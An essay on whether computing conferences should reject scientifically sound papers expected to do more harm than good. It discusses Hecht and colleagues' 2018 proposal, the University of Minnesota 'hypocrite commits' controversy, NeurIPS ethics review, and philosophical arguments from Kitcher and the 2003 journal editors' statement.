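# Should conferences publish research that does more harm than good?

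## The question and the terms it needs

Computing research can be correct and original and still leave the world worse off once people use it. A method for imitating a voice from a short recording can give speech back to a patient who has lost it, but it can also help a fraudster pose as somebody's daughter on the phone. Computer scientists publish such work mainly at academic conferences, where reviewers have traditionally asked only whether the science is good. Since 2018 the field has argued over whether reviewers should also consider a paper's effects on the world, and whether a conference should reject a sound paper that it expects to do more harm than good.

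### Why a conference's decision matters

Computing researchers publish mainly at peer-reviewed conferences, whereas researchers in most sciences save their important work for journals. *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025), written for the Computing Research Association, advises universities to rate a conference paper at least as highly as a journal article and notes that acceptance rates can fall below 20%. Departments use this advice in career decisions. Swarthmore College's *CS Department Tenure Guidelines*, for example, describe conferences as the typical premier venue, and the department sends the Association's document to the college's tenure committee with the candidate's file.

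Acceptance also brings readers. NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences on machine learning, received 21,575 submissions in 2025 and accepted 5,290, about a quarter (NeurIPS, 2025). For its December 2026 meeting, it invited presentations of 88 papers that journals had already accepted, so that the work would "get increased visibility" (NeurIPS, 2026). It also asks for a plain summary of each accepted paper, in up to 150 words, with journalists and policymakers among the intended readers. When a conference refuses a paper, the authors therefore lose a credential and some of their audience, though they can still post the work online themselves.

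### The question as posed in 2018

Brent Hecht, a computer scientist then at Northwestern University, and eleven co-authors raised the question in a 2018 blog post for the Association for Computing Machinery, the largest society of computer scientists. The version now in circulation, *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021), asks whether the leading conferences should publish a paper that reviewers and authors agree "will do more harm than good", even after they allow for future research and policy. Hecht and his colleagues answered yes, provided that the research community judges its members more actively on the projects they choose.

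The question as worded assumes that the authors share the reviewers' view of the paper and that the verdict already allows for later inventions. This rules out the easy objections that the reviewers have misread the paper or that a later invention will undo the harm. Real authors will seldom concede so much, so in practice a conference faces a weaker version of the question, in which the reviewers agree among themselves but the authors may not agree with them.

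### Harm in the study and harm from the result

Arguments about research ethics often fail to distinguish research-process harm from downstream impact, though the two call for different remedies. Research-process harm is harm that researchers do while carrying out a study, for example to participants or to people whose data they use. Downstream impact is what happens because others use, build on or misuse the result.

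A study of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, is a clear case of research-process harm. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota wanted to know whether an attacker could get security holes into open-source software by hiding them in small repairs that look helpful, which they called "hypocrite commits". In August 2020 they sent the kernel's developers three faulty patches and a valid one from anonymous Gmail addresses. They explained in the University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021) that they did not ask permission because developers who knew of the study would have watched for the patches. None of the faulty patches entered the kernel.

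The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, accepted the resulting paper with ratings in the top 5% of submissions. One reviewer had briefly raised an ethical concern, but nobody took it up. After the two researchers posted their abstract on Twitter that November, critics complained that the pair had experimented on people. The chairs then asked the researchers to consult their university's review board. The board decided that the study was not human-subjects research, and the paper stayed in the programme.

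A second dispute with the same research group, in April 2021, led the whole program committee to investigate. IEEE S&P (2021) concluded that the study had violated the autonomy of people it affected, and that an experiment on a simulated software project would have taught as much or more with far less risk. The committee also found that the review board had received too little detail about the experiment. The authors withdrew the paper before the chairs could hold a vote on retracting it. Wu and Lu (2021) admitted in their letter that they had wasted the developers' effort. Developers had to do more work after the experiment was over. A reader commenting under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) pointed out that the Linux Foundation's advisory board had thanked 85 developers for rechecking the university's code.

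The researchers' actions caused all the harm to the developers, and a better method would have avoided most of it. A conference may still refuse such a paper so that its authors do not benefit from misconduct, and Wu and Lu gave much the same reason for withdrawing theirs. But neither of the committee's two ethical findings concerned the risk that attackers might read the paper and copy the technique. That risk is a downstream impact, and the developers' consent would not have changed it.

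In the United States, universities already have institutional review boards that look at research-process harm, and a board must approve most studies on people before they begin. Its review is largely limited to the study itself. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks it weighs. The rule lists effects on public policy as an example.

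The boundary leaves some room for interpretation. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), by the federal advisory committee SACHRP, recommends that boards also protect bystanders and communities when the harm follows directly from the research. Its example is a study of aggression in the younger brothers of juvenile offenders. Stigma that falls on the families counts as a direct effect, even when it comes from the findings. The possibility that officials will read the findings and put such families under surveillance does not count, because it depends on a chain of later decisions. Misuse of a published algorithm nearly always depends on such a chain.

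Much computing research never reaches a review board. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, explained that boards at universities such as their own, Stanford, do not count a study of an algorithm as research on human subjects, so they do not review most work on artificial intelligence. A paper on a voice-imitation method may therefore reach a conference before anyone examines the method's effect on telephone fraud. SACHRP saw a similar gap for studies that use data with the names removed, whose findings can still hurt a group or community. It said that journal editors share responsibility for such harm with sponsors, institutions and investigators.

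### What reviewers would be rejecting

With research-process harm set aside, reviewers might turn a paper down for flawed science, for undisclosed impact or for net harm.

The hypocrite commits paper also had flawed science. When the committee checked the patches, it found that the experiments did not convincingly support the main claims. A paper with undisclosed impact may be sound, but its authors have not discussed what could go wrong. Hecht and colleagues wanted reviewers to insist that authors discuss all reasonable effects of their work, good and bad. Authors of a paper on generating video, for instance, would have to address privacy and damage to democratic debate. Authors can fix undisclosed impact by adding an impact statement, a passage on the work's likely good and bad effects on society. A conference can enforce this through conditional acceptance, which takes effect only if the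 authors make the required changes.

A paper can be net harmful even if its experiments hold up and its authors have described the dangers candidly. Refusal on impact grounds means rejecting a scientifically sound paper because of its expected downstream impact. The 2018 question is only about this kind of rejection. A conference can require every author to be candid about dangers and still publish every sound paper it receives.

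Some conferences now use ethics review, in which a second group of specially recruited reviewers examines papers that raise ethical concerns. NeurIPS had 641 ethics reviewers and 21,921 technical reviewers in 2025. Ethics review covers many concerns, including consent, privacy, missing disclosures and downstream impact, so a paper rejected after ethics review was not necessarily rejected because of its impact.

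Doing research, publishing it and deploying it are also separate acts, controlled by different people. Funders help decide whether a project starts. At Stanford, Bernstein and colleagues ran a scheme that released grant money only after researchers had discussed the risks to society with a panel. It handled 41 proposals in its first year. They argued that a conference comes too late for this kind of influence, because researchers have already settled on their data, models and methods. Companies and governments make most decisions about deployment. A firm can sell voice-imitation software without submitting a paper, and a published method may never become a product. The conference decides only about publication, so someone who thinks a project should never have begun still has to show why the finished paper should not be published.

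### Net harm, with a worked example

Publishing a paper does net harm if the expected harms exceed the expected benefits, compared with not publishing it. "Expected" means each outcome is weighted by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of a harm of size 50 counts as 5.

Because this definition compares publishing with not publishing, it counts only the harm and benefit that publication causes. Fraud that criminals already commit with existing tools does not count against a new paper, because it would go on either way. If another laboratory is about to release the same method, most of the harm and most of the benefit would occur anyway and is excluded. The definition also requires more than dual use, which means that a result can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Nearly every computing method is dual-use to some degree, and most do far more good than harm.

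Mitigation, meaning later research, technology or policy that would reduce a paper's harms, complicates weighing those harms against the paper's benefits. Hecht and colleagues proposed that a paper that looks harmful on its own should describe such measures. They expected that this would usually reveal a way to make the overall effect positive. Much then depends on whether anyone carries out the measures.

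Suppose that a voice-imitation paper has benefits of 40 and harms of 100, in arbitrary units. Taken alone, it has a net impact of 40 − 100 = −60. Now suppose that a future detector could recognise imitated voices and remove a share *r* of the harm, and that the probability of somebody building it is *p*. If the detector arrives, the remaining harm is 100(1 − *r*); if it does not, the harm stays at 100. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

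net impact = 40 − 100(1 − *pr*).

The results for two detectors, one that removes 80% of the harm and one that removes half of it, are as follows.

| Probability that somebody builds the detector (*p*) | Net impact if it removes 80% of the harm | Net impact if it removes 50% of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −60 | −60 |
| 0.5 | −20 | −35 |
| 0.75 | 0 | −22.5 |
| 0.9 | +12 | −15 |
| 1 | +20 | −10 |

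With the better detector, the paper is net harmful at *p* = 0.5 and net beneficial at *p* = 0.9. Two reviewers could agree on the benefits, the harms and the quality of the detector, and still reach opposite verdicts because one thinks it more likely that somebody will build it. With the weaker detector, the paper is net harmful even if somebody is certain to build it. This paper does more good than harm only if the product *pr* exceeds 0.6.

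An author who only names a possible detector has therefore shown little. Reviewers would need reason to believe that a person or company has the money and motive to build it, and that it will work against people trying to evade it. If a third of the harm occurs before the detector is ready, *r* cannot be higher than two thirds, and *p* must then exceed 0.9. The formula also favors the paper by treating the detector as free. But if reviewers estimate *p* for a world without the paper, they could set it too low and judge the paper too harshly, because publication may itself prompt somebody to start building the detector.

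The 2018 question concerns papers that remain below zero after reviewers have made these allowances as honestly as they can.

### Four answers

Hecht and colleagues would publish such a paper and hold the researcher to account, by making it harder for someone who keeps choosing harmful projects to get a job, tenure or promotion. Supporters of refusal would reject it, because they see no reason for a scientific community to lend its name and audience to work it believes will hurt people. Defenders of merit-only review would judge papers on scientific quality alone and leave downstream impact to others, such as funders and legislators. Those who favour restrictions would publish the paper in part, later or to fewer people, for example by describing the voice-imitation method but withholding the code that makes it easy to use.

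## Publish, but hold researchers to account: the 2018 proposal

Hecht and his co-authors wrote as members of the Future of Computing Academy, then a new group within the Association for Computing Machinery. They posted their proposal on 29 March 2018 to start a discussion, and it had no official force. But they encouraged reviewers to apply it immediately to the papers in their queues.

### The complaint and the evidence for it

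Hecht and colleagues complained that computing researchers advertise the expected benefits of their work to society but leave out the harms. They called this "a serious and embarrassing intellectual lapse".

A later study of machine-learning papers supports part of the complaint. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) examined the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and graded how well the paper connected its project to a need in society. Sixty-eight papers mentioned no such need, 17 named one without explaining the connection, and 15 gave at least some justification, which was rigorous in only four cases. Two papers mentioned possible negative effects, and only one of those discussed them. The other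 98 included work on identifying people in images, swapping faces and synthesising video.

The charge that authors ignore harms fits this group very well, since only two papers named a danger. The charge that they advertise social benefits fits less well, since two thirds of the papers did not mention society's needs. Still, 32 papers did name a need, so authors who discussed society nearly always focused on the positive.

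The sample consists of influential papers from one branch of computing, all published before NeurIPS began to require impact statements in 2020. The count would also have missed warnings that appeared only in a methods section. The study measured what authors wrote about, so it doesn't show how many of the 100 papers were net harmful. It supports requiring authors to disclose more, but not punishing anyone.

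### From disclosure to publication

Hecht and colleagues illustrated their plan with an imaginary health paper. The imagined researchers use people's movements or social media posts to predict illness and praise the benefits of early diagnosis. They do not mention that their method requires tracking many people and sharing their data, or that insurers could use the predictions to treat people unequally. The data also come mainly from people who own devices and have internet access, so the results would be skewed towards them.

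Reviewers following the proposal would reject this paper because it describes its impacts inaccurately. Its authors could answer the objection by discussing privacy, security and discrimination rigorously.

The duty to disclose would also apply to papers with no obvious human subject. Hecht and colleagues wanted researchers who work on data storage or graphics processors to consider that cheap storage and fast computation encourage companies to collect everything they can about their users and keep it indefinitely. They also wanted these researchers to list possible remedies, such as software that automates compliance with European privacy law.

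Once the health paper's authors have disclosed the harms, they would be wise to argue that the work does more good than harm, or to explain what further research or policy would make it so. But Hecht and colleagues made this argument optional for papers. Even if the authors and reviewers agree that the paper will do net harm whatever anyone does later, the conference still publishes it. Researchers who keep choosing such projects suffer later in their careers.

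In 2020, NeurIPS directed its authors to the proposal for guidance, and Hecht restated the reviewer's role. Jessica Hullman (2020), in *The NeurIPS 2020 broader impacts experiment*, quotes him as writing that "it's not your job as a reviewer to judge submissions for their impacts". He said reviewers should judge how rigorously authors disclose those impacts, and be generous while standards are still developing. On this view, a reviewer who believes a paper is net harmful should not vote against it for that reason.

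Few authors will share that belief and say so in print, but Hecht has told of a student who did not want their own research to succeed. Students often work on projects that a supervisor chose and a funder paid for, so those most willing to admit that a project is harmful may have the least power to drop it.

### Why grant proposals face a stricter test

Hecht and colleagues were tougher on grant applications. Their example is a proposal for robots that care for older and disabled people at home. The applicants promise lower costs and less repetitive work, but leave out the possible loss of jobs in a sector that employs more than a million people in the United States. Like the health paper, this proposal would fail for describing its impacts inaccurately. To pass, the applicants would have to disclose the possible job losses and also either argue convincingly that the project does net good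 or say what additional work would be needed to achieve that.

| What the authors or applicants do | Paper | Grant proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out reasonably foreseeable harms | Reject | Reject |
| Disclose the harms and make a convincing case for net benefit, with further work if necessary | Publish | Eligible for funding |
| Disclose the harms but make no convincing case | Publish; repeated choices count in the author's career | Reject |

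The bottom row shows that the proposal lets reviewers turn down sound work because of its expected effects, but only before the work begins. Hecht and colleagues justified the difference partly by who pays for the work. Home-care workers pay taxes, some of which could fund research that eliminates their jobs. The public makes no comparable contribution to a conference.

Timing is another reason for the stricter test. If a funder rejects a project, it may never happen, and the applicants can still redesign it easily. By the time a conference sees the paper, the method exists and the researchers can post it online. However, grant reviewers have to judge the effects of a result that nobody has obtained yet, so they apply the stricter test with the least evidence. Applicants who are allowed to describe additional work can also promise a remedy that nobody later funds.

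Some funders have moved in this direction. Stanford, for example, reviews grant proposals for risks to society. In January 2023, a task force set up at the request of the US Congress recommended that reviewers consider societal impact when researchers apply to use a planned public resource for AI research, according to *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative Societal Impact* (Deng, Barocas and Vaughan, 2024). Neither scheme covers companies that pay for their own projects, and such companies matter more than they used to. In the sample Birhane and colleagues studied, the share of papers with a corporate author rose from 24% in 2008 and 2009 to 55% in 2018 and 2019.

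### How people received it

The proposal set off a long and combative argument on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Axios (2018) reported in *Confronting demons of the computer age* that one commenter objected that engineers are not philosophers and lack the tools for such judgements. Zhedong Zheng, a doctoral student in Sydney, told Axios that bad people can always misuse new technology and that researchers cannot control them. Zheng worked on software that follows a person from one camera to the next, which could help a mother find a child lost in an amusement park or help a government watch everybody.

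Zheng's example shows that the objection counts little against disclosure. An author who cannot control what governments do with camera software can still write two sentences about surveillance, even without training in philosophy. The objection is much stronger against the career penalty, which holds researchers responsible for a balance of good and harm that depends largely on other people's decisions. A defender of the penalty would have to answer that researchers choose their projects, and that some projects are far more likely to be misused than others.

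Other researchers sided with Hecht. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, told Axios that the reluctance to deal with ethical consequences was an abdication of responsibility. Joseph Redmon, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, called it moral laziness. Redmon had included a note on researchers' responsibility for harm in a paper about his image-recognition algorithm. He added it after a member of the military told him at a conference how exciting it would be to use the algorithm on drone footage. In a speech that July, Hecht compared his colleagues' choice to that of people in the oil and tobacco industries, who could tell their grandchildren that they were only doing their jobs.

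Academic writers also discussed the proposal. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a report on how research might reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity, quotes it at length and applies the same approach to the research directions it recommends. In *Cyborg Perspectives on Computing Research Reform* (2019), Williams and Gilbert were more sceptical that computing would become more ethical if researchers and reviewers had to consider the consequences of every study.

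Nearly all of this argument was about disclosure, the part of the proposal that conferences later adopted in various forms. The proposal's answer on whether to publish net-harmful papers, and the career penalty that goes with it, drew far less attention.

### The comparison with plagiarism

To explain how a profession might hold its members to account, Hecht and colleagues likened antisocial research to plagiarism. Plagiarism does damage researchers' careers, but the comparison is awkward for Hecht and colleagues because conferences also refuse to publish plagiarised papers. If choosing harmful projects is a similar offence, conferences seem to have a reason to reject the resulting papers.

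The best reply is that readers lose nothing when a conference rejects a plagiarised paper, because its contents are already in print under somebody else's name. But a harmful paper may contain a true and original result. Other scientists could build on it, and people who want to defend against the method could study it.

This shows that the two kinds of paper differ, but it doesn't give a reason to publish. Reviewers judge a paper net harmful after counting all its expected benefits, including what scientists and defenders would learn. In the earlier example of the voice-imitation paper, the benefits came to 40 and the harms to 100. If the 40 already includes the value of the new knowledge, a defender of publication can't count that value again to offset the remaining 60, and needs another argument. One possible argument, about what science owes society, is that a scientific community should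 keep a complete record of sound results even if this does the public some harm. A defender could also question whether the paper really is net harmful, on the grounds that reviewers estimate harm too badly for their agreement to settle the matter.

The comparison with plagiarism has a second weakness, which affects the penalty. Professions usually reserve their heaviest penalties for clear and deliberate breaches. Plagiarism fits that description because a committee can establish it by comparing two texts, the rule against it is clear in advance, and plagiarists hide what they did. It is harder to put the research in the 2018 question in that class. Its net harm is a forecast on which reasonable people can disagree widely, and the researcher has told the reviewers everything.

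### Who would judge a career

If reviewers are not meant to judge impacts, someone else has to identify the researchers who keep choosing harmful projects. In universities, hiring and promotion committees would have to do this, along with the outside experts who write to them. These committees already treat conference acceptances as a sign of quality. When a candidate has published a net-harmful paper at a leading conference, each department would therefore have to decide how to weigh the credential against the harmful choice of project.

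Judging careers does have advantages over judging papers. A committee that looks back over six years can see what became of the early work, while a conference reviewer can only predict it. The committee can also look for a pattern, which protects researchers from a single mistaken verdict. Suppose a panel wrongly condemns one in ten harmless projects. A conference that followed the panel's verdicts would reject a tenth of harmless papers. If a penalty required three condemned projects out of three, and the errors were independent, a researcher with three harmless projects would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being penalized.

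This protection is weaker than it looks. A researcher with 30 harmless papers would expect three wrong verdicts over a career, so a committee would have to consider the proportion of papers judged harmful, not the number. The errors also wouldn't be independent, because a panel that disapproves of all research on face recognition will condemn every paper by somebody who works on it, and these repeated mistakes will look like a pattern of harmful research. The consequences are also more serious, since an author whose paper is rejected can send it elsewhere the next month, but somebody refused tenure usually loses their job.

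It would also be hard to blame the right people. Some of the research that Deng and colleagues reviewed found that computing researchers may care a good deal about society and still compromise to satisfy collaborators, funders and peer reviewers. University committees also have no say over researchers in companies, and a company might promote someone for a project that a university would hold against them. Deng and colleagues interviewed 25 such researchers and found that workplace cultures that put innovation and speed first influence how they deal with the effects of their work.

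The penalty could also undermine the disclosure that the rest of the proposal depends on. Hecht told Quartz in 2020 that having to present work with openly stated harms "over and over again" would affect what people choose to do. It might, but it could also make them less willing to state the harms. Hullman noticed this problem in the NeurIPS rules, under which a candid impact statement could alert a reviewer to an ethical concern the reviewer would otherwise have missed. This makes it slightly safer for an author to keep quiet about a danger that reviewers have not spotted. If the statement could also count against the author at every later promotion, the incentive to keep quiet would be much stronger, and hardly anybody would agree with reviewers that a paper was net harmful. Committees could reduce the problem by judging the projects themselves and giving credit for candour, but they would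 then have to identify the harms without much help from the person who knows the work best.

A milder form of career accountability uses rewards. In *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research*, Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues (2024) point out that more careful researchers may publish fewer papers and so look less productive. They want tenure and promotion committees to allow for this and to give credit to ethics reviewers. A department could do both without deciding whether anybody's work is net harmful. But rewarding care does little about the kind of researcher Hecht and colleagues had in mind, who carefully describes the dangers of each project and then starts another one just as bad.

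## The case for refusing to publish

Hecht and colleagues would publish a paper that does more harm than good and hold its author responsible later. Supporters of refusing to publish object that the conference would reward the author and rely on someone else to take the reward back. Their argument has four premises.

1. Accepting a paper gives its authors attention, prestige and a better chance of a job or promotion.
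2. A scientific body should not knowingly give these rewards to work that it judges net harmful.
3. No author has a right to a place in a conference's programme, so refusing a paper does not ban anybody's speech.
4. The reviewers have already counted the remedies that later research, technology or policy may bring.

Therefore the conference should refuse the paper. The premises about reward are the main support for this conclusion. The other two are replies to people who would publish anyway, either out of fairness to the author or because they hope someone will find a remedy.

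### Acceptance as a reward

The premise is about what acceptance does for an author, whatever the reviewers meant by it. A critic could reply that acceptance certifies only that the science is sound, just as an examiner can give a high mark to a thesis on nerve gas without recommending nerve gas. A tenure committee will still count the paper. Leading journal editors in the Journal Editors and Authors Group (2003) made a similar point about their own publications in *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security*. They wrote that findings in peer-reviewed journals carry "special status", which gives editors as well as authors particular responsibilities.

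Rewards also influence what other people work on. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) argues that conferences encourage careless and overhyped research when they accept flawed papers and give some of them prizes. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2026) suggests that junior researchers learn what to write from the papers they see at prestigious conferences. Neither paper measured this influence, and neither was about harmful research. Still, rewarding sound but harmful work could easily have the same effect. A student who sees a paper on tracking faces in a crowd win an award learns that such projects bring recognition.

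A conference could try to certify a paper without rewarding it, by accepting it but giving it no talk and no chance of a prize. The paper would get less attention, but its authors could still list it on their CVs.

### Whether a scientific body may reward harmful work

The second premise is more controversial. Many scientists think that their institutions exist to establish what is true, and that a conference fails at this if it rejects a sound result because of its consequences.

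In *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (2001) imagined that research could reveal how to cook broccoli, bananas and bluefish into an explosive far more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. He thought that even people who want science to be free of moral control might agree that researchers should stop there. If they do, they accept that some harms outweigh the value of a true result, and the remaining dispute is about how large the harm must be.

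But the example concerns a catastrophe, and most computing papers don't threaten one. Someone could suppress the explosive recipe and still publish the voice-imitation paper, which has benefits of 40 and harms of 100. They could argue that society should accept a moderate loss to protect the practice of open science, which produces large benefits and might weaken if conferences started making exceptions.

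Kitcher considered this objection too, and compared free inquiry to the rule that people should keep their promises. A society can have a strong practice of keeping promises and still allow someone to break one when keeping it would clearly do more harm. Scientists could likewise protect free inquiry in general and make exceptions only where the damage is clear. This reply works, but it narrows the premise. It supports refusing a paper that reviewers confidently rate at −60, but not one that they rate at −5 after a long argument.

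Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University and former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argues for refusing for a different reason, which is that accepting dubious studies weakens the field's criticism of deployed systems. If a conference publishes a method for identifying demonstrators from street cameras, and its members later protest when a police force buys a product that does this, the vendor can reply that their own conference selected the method as some of the year's best work.

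The vendor's reply would not make the product less harmful, and a well-informed official would ignore it, but the effect of public criticism depends partly on the critic's reputation. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise argue that accepting flawed papers undermines public trust in machine learning research. In computer security, outside opinion of the field was also one of four kinds of goal that came up when Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (*Reflection, Education, Consistency*, 2026) interviewed 20 members of that community about why its conferences have ethics procedures. Such interviews can show that people hold a view, but not how common it is or whether refusing papers improves a field's reputation. Kambhampati's argument is plausible, but nobody has shown how much a conference's programme influences a regulator or a customer.

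### No right to a place

NeurIPS turned down about three quarters of its submissions in 2025. The rejected researchers had no right to a place, and they could still give talks, post their work online or submit it elsewhere. The journal editors noted in 2003 that scientists also communicate through seminars, meetings and electronic posting.

An author can still fairly object to the reason for a rejection. Nobody has a right to a particular job, but an employer who turns down an applicant because of her religion has wronged her. An author who submitted a paper on the understanding that reviewers would judge only its science could likewise object if they rejected it for another reason. A conference can meet this objection by announcing the rule well in advance, applying it equally to famous and unknown authors, and letting authors answer the charge before it decides.

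Refusal is harder to defend if every leading conference adopts the same rule. Computing departments hire and promote largely on conference papers, so a joint refusal could end a line of research without banning it. Supporters of refusal have to accept this, since their purpose is partly to discourage such research. They can point out that funders already have this power and use it every year. But refusal is then a stronger measure than it sounds. If authors can easily reach their readers elsewhere, refusal restricts them less, but it is also likely to prevent less harm.

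### Remedies already counted

Defenders of publication often say that nobody can foresee what a discovery will lead to. Kitcher, setting out their view, cited abstract work on computation, which led to the word processor and the internet, and breeding experiments on fruit flies, which led to medical genetics. A reviewer listing the expected benefits of either project at the start would have missed nearly all the actual ones. Reviewers of a harmful paper may likewise fail to foresee a remedy it leads to.

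Reviewers may overlook a paper's harms as well as its benefits, so unforeseen consequences favour publication only if there is reason to expect them to be good. Defenders of publication do have a reason, because scientific knowledge has on the whole done people far more good than harm. Reviewers should therefore be somewhat more optimistic about any paper than its visible effects suggest. This could change the verdict on a paper that looks slightly harmful, but it is much less persuasive for a paper scored at −60, which reviewers have singled out because it looks so unlike ordinary research.

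The 2018 question assumes this premise, but a real conference would have to establish it for every paper. The argument is weakest here. Someone can accept all four premises and still oppose refusal in practice because they doubt that reviewers can tell which papers the premises apply to.

### A duty, a permission or a list

A conference persuaded by the argument could adopt any of three rules. Under a duty to refuse, it must reject any paper that reviewers agree is net harmful. Under a permission to refuse, its chairs may reject such a paper. Under a ban on named categories, it rejects every paper of a listed kind without weighing each one's harms and benefits.

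The four premises imply that conferences have a duty to reject harmful papers. If a scientific body should not knowingly reward harmful work, its chairs can't choose to accept a paper they have judged harmful. But this duty would also require them to reject every harmless paper they mistakenly judge harmful, and such mistakes matter a great deal when harmful papers are rare.

Suppose a conference receives 1,000 sound papers, of which ten are net harmful. Its panel identifies eight of the ten and wrongly judges 1% of the other 990, or about ten papers, to be harmful. The conference then rejects about 18 papers, more than half of them wrongly. Even so, rejecting these papers may do good overall. If each harmful paper would have done 60 units of harm and each harmless one 20 units of good, the conference prevents 480 units of harm and gives up about 200 units of good. If the panel misjudges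 3% of harmless papers, the conference gives up nearly 600 units and does more harm than good. The harm prevented equals the good lost when the error rate is about 2.4%. These figures assume that a rejected paper has no effect, which overstates both the harm prevented and the good lost.

A rule that permits chairs to reject harmful papers, but doesn't require it, lets them accept papers they have doubts about, so it should produce fewer mistaken rejections. It also lets them treat similar papers differently, and they may be readier to give a well-known laboratory the benefit of the doubt. Some security conferences give their chairs this discretion. According to Hantke and colleagues, the research ethics committees at these conferences can only recommend rejection. The programme chairs decide, and they have sometimes published a paper with a statement about its ethics attached. Interviewees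 in the study said that denying publication to unethical research was an important goal. They counted damage from publication, such as revealing an unknown security hole, as harm, along with damage done during a study.

### The journal editors' statement of 2003

The closest precedent for a duty to refuse comes from biology. After the September 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed, scientists and politicians worried that terrorists might learn from published research. The National Academy of Sciences held a public workshop on the problem in Washington on 9 January 2003, and a group of journal editors, scientists and officials met separately the next day. Those who signed the resulting statement included the editors of *Science*, *Nature* and *PNAS*, officials from the White House science office and the Department of Energy, and the head of the American Library Association's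 Office for Intellectual Freedom.

Nearly all of the editors agreed that some information is too dangerous to publish. They wrote that an editor may sometimes conclude that "the potential harm of publication outweighs the potential societal benefits", and that the paper then "should be modified, or not be published". They left that judgement to the individual editor. This policy allows editors to reject a paper because of its impact, which is the opposite of the answer Hecht and colleagues later gave for computing.

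The signatories had an easier problem than a computing conference does. They worried about one kind of misuse that could cause mass death, by people nearly everybody regards as enemies. Computing papers more often contribute to fraud, surveillance or discrimination, which harm many people and are sometimes the work of lawful companies and governments. Journal editors can also spend months negotiating changes with an author, while a conference has to decide by a fixed date.

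The policy had difficulties even in biology. The same statement committed journals to printing enough detail for other scientists to repeat an experiment, and that detail may be just what a terrorist needs. Critics doubted that editors and referees could judge objectively which papers were dangerous. The signatories admitted that they could not yet capture the dangerous information "with lists or definitions".

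### Bans on named categories

A list of what a venue won't publish works best when anyone can tell whether a paper falls under it. IOP Publishing says in *Inappropriate images* that it will not consider papers featuring the Lena image, a cropped photograph from a 1972 issue of *Playboy* that engineers long used to test image-processing methods. It considers the picture and its history incompatible with its commitment to including everyone in science. An editor can check for the picture in seconds, and an author can replace it without changing the research.

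Categories of research are much harder to define by their downstream impact. A ban on "surveillance research" would cover camera software that helps a parent find a lost child, while a ban on "software for tracking political opponents" would exclude almost no papers, because authors could describe such software as a tool for managing crowds. Still, one advantage of a list of banned categories over judging each paper separately is that researchers can read it before they start a project, when they can still choose another.

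Kitcher argued against such bans, although his work is an obvious place to look for a philosophical defence of them. He started from John Stuart Mill's idea that the most important freedom is to choose and pursue one's own vision of a good life. He thought some research could take this freedom away from people who already have less of it than others. According to Eigi's *Two Millian Arguments* (2012), Kitcher first made the case in a 1997 article and later worked it into his 2001 book.

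The argument concerns research into whether some disadvantaged group is naturally less suited to a desirable role. Kitcher set out five conditions under which scientists ought not to pursue it:

- Evidence for the group's inferiority would revive an old prejudice, while evidence against it would do little to remove the prejudice that remains.
- The revived prejudice would make the group's lives worse, for instance because governments would cut programmes that help its members. Evidence of equality would bring no comparable improvement.
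- The public tends to overrate the evidence for inferiority.
- The research will probably settle nothing, so that a careful judge would give the claim a probability of about one half.
- The public's bias is so strong that most people would treat such evidence as near proof.

When all five conditions hold, the group may lose a great deal from the research and has no real prospect of gaining. Kitcher suspected that some work on the biology of sex and race differences met them. He thought the history of such research gave good evidence of public bias and of how hard the questions are to settle. He was less sure about the social effects, which he said would take much more sociological work to show.

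Kitcher also answered people who compare today's researchers on racial difference to Galileo. Galileo contradicted what nearly everybody in his society believed, so people were biased against his claims. A modern scientist who reports that one race is less intelligent contradicts what most academics say in public, but many people outside universities are already inclined to agree. Kitcher replied to those who claim a duty to seek the truth that the duty to protect people whose lives already go badly is far less controversial.

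Kitcher called a ban a "further, illegitimate, step". If a government prohibited research on race and intelligence, he expected people to conclude that the authorities knew what it would find and wanted to hide it, which would strengthen the prejudice the ban was supposed to contain. He thought that withdrawing public money would probably backfire in the same way. He also doubted that scientists would hold back voluntarily, because those drawn to such topics would find reasons to think that his conditions for holding back did not apply to them. Scott Aikin and Robert Talisse call Kitcher's proposal inadequate and instead offer norms for communicating controversial findings.

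Some computing research comes close to meeting Kitcher's five conditions. A program said to recognise criminals from photographs of their faces could rest on weak evidence, appeal to an old prejudice and hurt people who already attract police attention. Kitcher's argument gives the researchers a reason to drop the project. It also gives a conference a reason to hesitate before refusing the paper, since the researchers could present themselves as victims of censorship.

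The voice-imitation paper does harm because its method works, not because it misleads the public about a group of people, so the five conditions give no reason to refuse it. But Kitcher's objection to bans doesn't apply either, because a public belief that the authorities are hiding something doesn't help a fraudster. Supporters of refusal can still argue, as Kitcher does, that the duty to seek the truth has limits and that free inquiry can survive a few clear exceptions.

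### What recent position papers ask for

NeurIPS and ICML now have special tracks for position papers, which argue for a view or a course of action. Yang and colleagues examined 191 submissions to these tracks from 2025 and classified three quarters of them as proposals to adjust existing practice.

In *Stop the Nonconsensual Use of Nude Images in Research*, Cintaqia, Arya and colleagues (2025) object to how researchers build software for detecting nudity, and end with a call to action for publishing venues. They reviewed 153 computing papers that used real nude images. More than half reprinted some of the images as examples, sometimes with the person's face showing. Almost two thirds created new datasets, and five made these publicly available. None discussed whether the people in the pictures had consented. In a shorter version of the work, Cintaqia and colleagues also asked for such images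 to be removed from research repositories.

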